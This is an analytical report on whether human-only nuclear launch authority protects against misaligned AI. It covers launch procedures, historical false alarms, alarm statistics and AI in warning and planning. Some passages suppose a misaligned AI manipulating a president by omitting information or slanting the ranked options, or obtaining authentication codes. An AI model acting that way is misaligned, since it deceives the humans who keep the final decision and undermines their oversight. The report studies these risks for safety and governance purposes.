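# Human-Only Authority over Nuclear Launch as a Safeguard against AI

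## What human-only launch authority is and how a launch order travels

Human-only launch authority is the principle that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. Governments mostly express it as a promise to keep a "human in the loop". China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each made some version of that promise, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

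Much of the concern behind the promise is about accidents, such as software misreading a radar track. Some people also want the rule to hold against misaligned AI, systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Armed forces increasingly use AI in intelligence, cyber defence and weapons, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) says a misaligned military system could become an "active liability". A society defended by AI systems that nobody can verify needs at least a few safeguards that work without those systems.

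Control of nuclear weapons is the most obvious candidate for human-only authority. A failure would do more damage there than almost anywhere else, and launch decisions already depend on people, sealed codes and Cold War procedures. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) writes that the older American equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet, though she expects modernisation to make it more vulnerable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls nuclear command and control "the clearest red line" among the military uses of AI. There are also few other safeguards. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the superpowers spent decades working out ways to manage the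 risk of nuclear war, and nothing comparable exists yet for AI more advanced than people.

"Human in the loop" has a fairly exact meaning for conventional weapons. Under a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop when the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected the target and authorised the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not wait for approval. The meaning is looser for nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, puts "meaningful human control" first among five principles for using AI in this field. But states have not settled what that phrase or "human in the loop" covers, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

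### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support the decision whether to launch, and carry the order to the crews who fire the missiles. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expects the country to spend $154 billion to sustain and modernise it from 2025 through 2034.

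In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions of nuclear command and control: monitoring the situation, planning, supporting the decision, directing the forces once the president has decided, and managing the forces day to day. Launching is only part of one of these functions. Many of the systems also serve conventional forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) calls this entanglement, and it makes it hard to separate nuclear software from ordinary military software.

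NC3 designers must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the right person orders their use, even during a surprise attack, and never work otherwise. These demands conflict, and each nuclear-armed state balances them differently. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of all nine such states, calls this the "always/never" dilemma, a term it takes from the political scientist Peter Feaver.

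In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, an arrangement called sole authority. NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council policy paper, first put it in writing, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may consult advisers, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

### A launch on warning, step by step

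Launch on warning means launching after sensors have detected an attack but before the incoming warheads land. US officials also use the term "launch under attack". Launch on warning is the most demanding case for the human-only rule because the decision-maker has the least time. Knight-Boyle gives the fullest public account of the sequence, based partly on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States.

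Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado), STRATCOM (the command in Nebraska responsible for US nuclear forces), and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They are more likely to alert the president if other intelligence is consistent with an attack and if the country is already in a crisis. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they started. The military compares the two kinds of sensor because they work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not affect the other. A president might still decide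 before the radar data arrive.

The officers on duty then set up a conference. Normally they would bring in increasingly senior people until someone asked for the president, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge at the Pentagon opens a formal decision conference. The STRATCOM commander would brief the president on the options, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could comment, though in an emergency any of these three might be out of reach.

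The president chooses from a book of prepared strike options kept in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries close by at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a quick decision, and the simplified version reminded one former aide of a breakfast menu. Preparing the options takes years. The president sets objectives, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the result. The president can also wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new option. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons for an entirely new purpose.

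To authenticate the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only shows the command centre that the caller is the president, and does not unlock any weapon.

The command centre converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. All of this can take as little as one minute.

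Launch crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with a sealed set from a safe. Two-person rules prevent any officer from acting alone. Crews of land-based missiles enter the number of the strike plan and turn their keys at the set time. After that, nobody can recall or disarm the missiles, which reach Russia in under half an hour.

The technical checks after the president's decision test only where the order came from, not whether the warning behind it was true. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and Kehler says that a president who asked for a strike out of the blue would face questions first. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate briefing on launch authority, expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. When a president decides under an apparent attack, there is hardly time for consultation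 or refusal.

### How many minutes the president has

An incoming missile's flight time limits how long the United States has to respond before impact. Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis subtract the time American crews need after an order, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. From a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 minutes for land-based missiles and 18 for submarines to cover everything before the order, from the first satellite signal to the president's choice.

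The president gets only part of that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best, after allowing for the time needed to confirm that an attack is real and to get the missiles out of their silos.

| Stage | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile, Russia to the United States | about 30 | Congressional Research Service |
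| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | about 15 | Congressional Research Service |
| Satellites detect the launch | almost immediate | Knight-Boyle |
| Radars pick up a land-based missile | about 10 after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| President weighs the options | under 10 | Congressional Research Service |
| The same, on a stricter count | 2 to 3 at best | Lewis |
| Command centre sends the order | about 1 | Knight-Boyle |
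| US land-based missiles fire after the order | 2 | Brown and Lewis |
| US submarine missiles are ready after the order | 12 | Brown and Lewis |
| The same, on another estimate | about 15 | Knight-Boyle |

Both figures for the president's share are estimates that assume the longer flight. An attack from a nearby submarine would leave thirteen minutes (fifteen minus two) for detection, assessment, conference and decision together.

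The deadline comes mainly from the command system and the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an attacker can destroy. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president who is willing to risk the silos can wait. However, William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argue in *The Button* that US policy pushes the president towards launching under attack. Other analysts reply that the president has both prompt and delayed options, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The deadline applies only to an incoming attack, and a president who is considering using nuclear weapons first could have days or weeks to decide.

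### Authority in Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France

The other four states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers also place the launch decision at or near the top of their leadership, but they differ in who else is involved. Lewis and Tertrais described these arrangements in 2019, and some details may have changed since.

Russian military doctrine gives the launch decision to the president, but he prepares the authorisation together with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and the General Staff holds the codes. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether the minister or the chief can block a launch. Russia also has Perimeter, a backup in case the leadership is dead or cut off.

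In China, the Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces. Xi Jinping chaired the commission chosen in 2017 and was its only civilian member, so Lewis and Tertrais concluded that the decision to launch would probably be his alone.

Only the British prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two officials, one military and one civilian, authenticate the order. Each prime minister also writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, so a British launch order can be a decision that a person made years earlier.

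France's president can order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone. The chief of the defence staff ensures that the forces carry out the order, and a separate security chain verifies that the order came from a legitimate authority.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a nuclear strike from the ability to carry it out. In most nuclear-armed states, the legal right to order a strike belongs to people much higher in the chain of command than those who control the physical means, and no single person has both. A pledge about who may decide concerns authority, but whether a machine could gain the ability to launch depends on codes, locks and crews.

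### Four things a machine could do

A machine can enter this sequence in at least four roles, and the human-only rule does not treat them alike.

In the launching role, a machine sends the order, or allows others to send it, without a fresh decision by the national leader. This is the clearest case of what the rule forbids. A state might still want such a machine to make its threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a leader can achieve this by giving up some control over nuclear use, and they count a Soviet Cold War system as a precedent.

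Software could also choose targets. Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive targeting", in which a program reorders the target list as new intelligence arrives, for instance after another missile launch. A person may still approve the strike, but the program has already determined much of what that person is approving. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, calls for keeping AI out of this role altogether.

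In what the military calls decision support, a machine advises by gathering and ranking information, interpreting it, or drafting options. The president or a general can still disagree. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for decision support and early warning, and secondarily for targeting.

The warning role comes first, when sensors and software detect a possible attack and help judge whether it is real. Early-warning systems are already semi-automated, but people still interpret their reports, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026).

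A government can keep a promise of human-only launch authority and still use AI for targeting, advice and warning. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France went further, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Informing that decision includes providing warning and advice. Even so, a human analyst who passes a machine's assessment on to the president meets the requirement for human involvement.

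### The argument for relying on the rule

The case for treating human-only authority as a safeguard against AI has four premises.

1. A nuclear weapon launches only on a valid order.
2. Only a human being can give a valid order.
3. That human's judgement does not depend on AI.
4. Every nuclear-armed state keeps the rule.

If all four premises hold, a misaligned AI cannot cause a nuclear strike. The first two alone support only the weaker conclusion that no AI can fire a nuclear weapon by itself in a country where they are true. The third is needed to conclude that a misaligned AI cannot cause a strike, and the fourth extends the result to the whole world. Each premise is a claim about equipment, law or human behaviour, and could turn out to be false.

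Decades of engineering support Premise 1. Past American reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines or bombers from causing a launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. Knight-Boyle considers an unintended launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. But the designers of these measures had human intruders and faulty parts in mind, and a capable AI opponent would test the measures differently.

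Premise 2 depends partly on political will. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* offers a reason for confidence in that will, arguing that voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed to hand the launch decision to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share it with anyone. Premise 2 also depends on the security of authentication codes. A code proves that the sender has it, which is evidence of a human sender only as long as no machine can obtain the code or imitate the person who holds it.

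The third premise looks the weakest. A president has to rely on reports of missiles and has minutes to act on them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that operators may lack the time or the information to challenge an AI system's mistake. A misaligned system could also influence the decision without making a mistake, by leaving something out or ranking the options so that one looked inevitable. Shanahan thinks that governments can ban automated launch fairly easily but that indirect influence is much harder to deal with, because leaders may not know that AI shaped what they were told. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Kimball notes that by March 2026 the head of STRATCOM was telling Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. That mission is broader than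 NC3, so the two statements do not strictly conflict. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and questioned what human control means once decision-makers rely on such assessments.

Public statements support premise 4, including a joint one by the American and Chinese presidents in November 2024 and an American reaffirmation in May 2026. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea, and it finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. The premise would be false if even one state quietly automated its launch decision.

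## Early warning sensors and the software that reads them

Most versions of the human-only rule allow AI in early warning, so the safeguard depends heavily on the satellites, radars and software used to alert a president that an attack is under way.

### From a heat signature to a warning

When an infrared satellite detects a missile's heat, software compares the signal with the signatures of earlier launches and joins successive sightings into a track, a record of where the object is going and how fast. Radars on the ground then search for the object itself. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this two-step design to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and the American warning system still uses that design.

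The last two satellites of the Defense Support Program left service in September 2026, 56 years after the first one was launched (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). A later fleet, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), continues their missile warning work. A new long-range radar in Alaska joined the warning mission in December 2025 (U.S. Space Force, *CFC LRDR operational acceptance*, 2025).

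Officers then judge what the data mean. In 1980 they did so in conference calls at three levels. The lowest level brought together the duty officers of four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, a backup Pentagon site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The highest-level conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. NORAD also sent national leaders "confidence assessments" of how far to believe a warning, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

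At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. By the time of their report, only four incidents in the two years had reached the second level. One was an old rocket body falling out of orbit, one was a Soviet exercise in which a submarine's missile seemed to be heading for the United States, and two were faults in NORAD's computers.

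### Why one kind of sensor is not enough

A warning satellite has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also picks up other sources of heat. The Defense Support Program satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as missiles. Radars have different weaknesses. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

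Infrared satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake, because a forest fire does not return a radar echo from above the horizon and the moon has no rocket plume. The military calls the use of two physical signals "dual phenomenology", and Hart and Goldwater considered it a fundamental feature of the American system. However, a leader who waits for the radars loses about a third of a land-based missile's flight time.

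Using two kinds of sensor protects only against errors that start in a sensor. The computers that combine and relay the data can also generate a false warning when neither kind of sensor has detected an attack, as happened twice within seven months.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, command post screens falsely showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post for nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

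According to the National Security Archive, the NORAD false alarm happened while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow ended up on the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Officers ended the alarm within minutes by checking the raw satellite data and calling the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, there was some scepticism from the beginning because tension with Moscow was low. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

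Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call in the middle of the night saying that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to the next alarm, on 3 June 1980. A nighttime call fits the June date better, because Forden says the November alarm started shortly before 9 a.m.

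At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the display cleared. Then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed 200 from submarines. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Real land-based missiles would have landed before the officers closed their last conference, which *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, places 32 minutes after the first false reading.

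The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers concluded that the data were false because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers changed erratically and differed from one command post to the next. Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

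Hart and Goldwater thought the episode had come nowhere near causing a war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that the operators gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data that showed no attack. They might find it even harder to dismiss an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, especially if NORAD could not explain how the system had reached it. The two judgements are compatible, since nobody came close to ordering a launch, but the officers still took half an hour to close an alarm that every command post had disbelieved within minutes.

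One of the repairs is relevant to AI. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's processed figures with data straight from the sensors.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a satellite sensor. The Soviet Union had begun using its first warning satellites only the year before. To avoid false alarms, the designers had aimed them at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and where clouds and snow would reflect less light towards the satellites. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds, and the system reported several missile launches.

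Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, judged the alarm to be false. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Popular accounts probably overstate his role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war, since several levels of command above him would also have had to believe the alarm. But Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glint had produced hundreds of false missiles. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the false alarm by adding satellites that viewed the missile fields from a second angle.

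In the fourth case, the radar data were correct. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it looked like an American submarine missile meant to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia's satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, so Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no larger attack behind the rocket.

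A satellite error caused the 1983 alarm, and satellites probably helped to end the one in 1995. In the two American cases, officers could compare the false display with data from the sensors themselves.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for almost never happens. A worked example shows how large the effect is. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the Space Force, reports that its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, or about 78,000 a year. The other figures here are assumptions:

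- One real attack happens per century, and it counts as one event.
- When an attack is real, the detector raises an alarm 99.9% of the time.
- When an event is harmless, the detector raises an alarm 0.1% of the time.

A century then has about 7.8 million events, and all but one are harmless. The detector raises about 7,800 false alarms (0.1% of 7.8 million) and almost certainly one true one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that any particular alarm is real:

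0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 7,800) ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,800.

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 7,800 times and wrong once. The example implies 78 false alarms a year, which is coincidentally also the number of possibly threatening detections that the command posts discussed in 1979.

An equally accurate radar, with errors independent of the satellite's, would wrongly confirm one in a thousand of the 7,800 false alarms. If only events that trigger both sensors count, about eight false alarms per century remain. The chance that a double alarm is real rises to 11%, nearly 900 times the chance with the satellite alone. Together, the two sensors would still catch 99.8% of real attacks.

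Even so, a double alarm is more likely to be false than real, though this depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times as likely, the same double alarm would have a 93% chance of being real. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, but doing so would also make a false alarm during a crisis much harder to dismiss.

Suppose next that a single AI model reads both feeds. A flaw in the model, or an event unlike anything in its training data, could make it misread both at once. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes with a false radar confirmation, there would be 780 false double alarms in the century, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to 0.13%. If the errors always coincide, the radar confirmation provides no additional evidence of an attack.

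| Arrangement | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 7,800 | 0.013% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | about 8 | 11% |
| Two sensors, one model, one error in ten shared | 780 | 0.13% |
| Two sensors, one model, all errors shared | 7,800 | 0.013% |

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and a model that weighs faint radar and infrared signals together might be more accurate than separate programs that each read one of them. The bigger loss is that officers who receive only a combined assessment cannot see whether each sensor's data contradict it. Officers ended the 1979 and 1980 alarms by checking the sensor data for such contradictions. A combined system could preserve that check if officers also received each sensor's data through separate, simpler software.

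### What the United States is building

The Space Force has been developing software to remove false tracks. Sodders reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, and none of the real events so far has been a nuclear attack. In 2022 a proposal to reduce false alarms with machine learning won a Space Force competition and $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real ones.

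An 80% cut would still leave 240 false alarms for every real event. The strength of the claim that the software discarded no real missile depends on how many real missiles the trial contained, which Sodders does not give. If the proportion matched normal operations, only about 83 of 100,000 tracks were real. A filter that rejected 3% of real missiles would still have an 8% chance of rejecting none of those 83. Missing a few missiles would not hide a large attack, but rejecting every missile of an unfamiliar type might.

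Northrop Grumman is the software's developer. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives 2025 as the planned start of operational use in the SBIRS ground stations. Descriptions differ on whether operators will see the tracks that the software flags as doubtful. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, in January 2024 that the software would still show doubtful tracks to the operator and leave the decision to that person. An officer can catch the software's mistake only if the track is still shown.

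Machine learning is also part of the system that processes the satellite data. Space Operations Command (2025) accepted new processing software for FORGE, the ground system, on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), describes the software as having "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says it made the system much more sensitive. Shanahan saw no sign that month of plans to put AI directly into NC3, but may have had a narrower meaning of AI in mind, since a program that picks faint signals out of an image does much less than one that assesses whether the country is under attack.

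The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) describes a system that would do more of the assessment. It is a call for proposals from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The system would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. It would classify events, attribute them to particular actors and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

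The unit wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in fully automated workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must quickly decide when and where to use them. Neither the call nor Peck's report connects the project with nuclear launch. But nuclear warning also relies on radar and satellite data, and a commander with access to such a system during a suspected attack would have good reason to consult it.

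This is close to the single model in the worked example. The Defense Innovation Unit does ask for some protection. The software must make its reasoning transparent and record where its data came from, which would let an analyst trace an alert back to a particular sensor, given enough time.

### Where AI would help and where it could fail

Reducing false alarms would be valuable. If a filter removed 80% of the satellite's false alarms in the worked example, the chance that an independently confirmed alarm is real would rise from 11% to 39%. Agahi adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Faster processing would also give people more time to think, provided commanders did not use the time for something else.

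Some of this does not need AI. A program that looked for unusual patterns might well have caught the random twos of June 1980, but an ordinary check that the outgoing message matched the incoming data, like the one NORAD added that year, would have caught them too.

The hardest problem for machine learning is the lack of examples. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers must train models on test flights, space launches, conventional missiles and simulations. The Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can use synthetic data. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a tool for analysing infrared satellite data, which its developers trained on synthetic data and then tried out with six Space Force operators. Simulations contain only what their designers thought of. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a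 simulation, and a model trained on similar material would probably have classified it as real with high confidence, because it looked exactly as an attack should.

Unfamiliar events are also difficult for warning systems. The alignment of sun, satellite and clouds in September 1983 may have been the first since the Soviet system entered service, and the Norwegian rocket was the largest that scientists had launched from that site. Machine learning tends to be least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and its confidence scores do not always fall when its reliability does. Stengel acknowledges that developers must add each new foreign weapon to the training data. Petrov got the right answer by thinking about how wars start, which he could not have learned from infrared data. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context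 to judge whether it is a threat.

Human judgement is not a dependable remedy either. Another officer might have believed the satellite warning in 1983, and people who work with a machine that is nearly always right may stop checking it, a tendency called automation bias. A fair comparison would test officers with and without AI on events that neither group has seen before, but such events are by definition hard to include in a test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier safety reviews assumed governments could adequately test the technology in nuclear systems, and that this may no longer be true.

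An enemy can also try to fool the software. If it learned which features a filter relies on, it could design a missile's flight to resemble the tracks that the filter discards, or stage harmless events that look like launches. Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that a real attack could arrive after a run of stray data, while officers were still looking for the fault. Separate sensors with separate software make deception harder, because the enemy has to imitate both a rocket's heat and its radar echo and get past two different programs. If one model reads everything, the enemy has only one program to defeat, and it could bypass the sensors by planting false data inside the computers.

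## AI in nuclear planning and in advice to commanders

A president who believes a warning still has to choose a response, and military planners will have prepared almost all of the options long before. AI could influence that choice in peacetime, when planners draft the options, or in a crisis, when advisers present them.

### How planners prepare a strike option

Planning begins with intelligence. Analysts study satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports, and summarise what weapons another country has, where it keeps them and how it might use them. Planners use the summaries to draw up a list of targets, such as missile silos, submarine bases and command bunkers. They then assign weapons to the targets, estimate the damage, and group the attacks into options that each serve one of the president's objectives.

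Software could help with all of these tasks. A language model can condense thousands of reports into a page, and an image classifier can search for mobile missile launchers. But each task builds on the one before, so a mistake in an intelligence summary can lead to a wrong target, and then to an option built around that target. The people who review the finished option may never see the original report that the software summarized incorrectly.

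Damage estimates are a good example of how much can depend on one number. To estimate the chance that a weapon will destroy its target, planners multiply several probabilities together, and American planners call the result "damage expectancy". Suppose an option has 50 targets, planners want at least a 90% chance of destroying each one, and their estimates for a single weapon are:

- 95% that it survives until launch
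- 90% that it works properly
- 90% that it gets past the enemy's defences
- 90% that it destroys the target if it arrives

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

A 69% chance is too low. Two weapons that fail independently raise it to just over 90%, so the option needs 100 weapons. If an AI system then studies the enemy's defences and lowers the third estimate from 90% to 70%, the chance falls to 54% for one weapon and 79% for two, so planners need three for each target, or 150 in all. The new estimate may well be right, but a president who opens the book sees an option with 150 weapons and has no particular reason to ask about the defences.

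### How three options can steer a choice

In a crisis, the staff add current information, such as new intelligence summaries, the condition of their own forces and a judgement of what the adversary will do next. They also have to shorten the list of plans, because a president with minutes to decide cannot compare dozens.

Suppose an adversary sinks an American warship with one small nuclear weapon, and the staff have four possible responses:

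- A: attack the base responsible with conventional missiles
- B: attack the same base with one nuclear weapon
- C: attack the adversary's forces in the region with 20 nuclear weapons
- D: attack the adversary's whole nuclear arsenal with several hundred nuclear weapons

The briefing has room for only three of the four options, so a program ranks them and drops one. The president who receives it might be someone who distrusts extremes and always takes the middle option, or someone who takes the first option that seems good enough and would be content with either A or B.

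| Options, in the order shown | President who takes the middle one | President who takes the first good enough |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B: one nuclear weapon | A: no nuclear weapons |
| B, C, D | C: 20 nuclear weapons | B: one nuclear weapon |
| C, B, A | B: one nuclear weapon | B: one nuclear weapon |

The first president switches from one nuclear weapon to 20 when D replaces A. The second switches from a conventional attack to a nuclear one when the original three options appear in reverse order. All six outcomes comply with the human-only rule. In every case a human makes the decision, can refuse, and reads an accurate description of each option.

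A real president can ask why there is no conventional option, and so can the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, if they are on the call. This helps only if someone thinks of the missing option and there is time to discuss it. Staff officers can also slant the list of options, by accident or on purpose, but they often disagree with each other, and a president can ask one of them to defend the list. If a single model has written the intelligence summary, estimated the damage and ranked the options, its errors may all bias the decision in the same direction, and the officer giving the briefing may not know why the list looks as it does.

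### What Strategic Command says about its use of AI

STRATCOM has been open about wanting AI for decision support. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, gave the fullest statement of this in October 2024, in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024). He said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage", by which he meant making faster and better decisions than an adversary. STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled but human-led tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short. Cotton also wanted automated analysis and displays to replace manual data entry as far as possible.

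Cotton said that AI could inform leaders' decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he promised a few weeks later that STRATCOM would never have a machine like WOPR, the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the film *WarGames*.

In a less familiar passage of the October speech, Cotton called for research into the risks of AI models, including their unexpected behaviour, their cascading effects, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". So the commander of US nuclear forces thought that AI could enter the process without anyone formally giving it a role, and that the military did not yet understand the risks well enough. Much of what the speech described was still an ambition. STRATCOM was struggling to use all its data,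 partly because the formats were incompatible and new systems waited a long time for approval.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in the same direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) quotes him on turning a "data advantage" into a decision advantage. Correll also made the March 2026 statement that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission. In the passage Kimball quotes, he said they let the command analyse and interpret vast streams of data, and linked this to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce.

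Before he took command, Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee in his written answers to *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that the commander "creates plans and conducts operations" to deter strategic attacks. He listed six responsibilities, including nuclear operations and NC3 but also military use of the electromagnetic spectrum. The March statement would be true whether AI drafted nuclear options or only sorted radio signals.

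In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, an outside assessment from June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They thought some nuclear work was continuing, and gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example.

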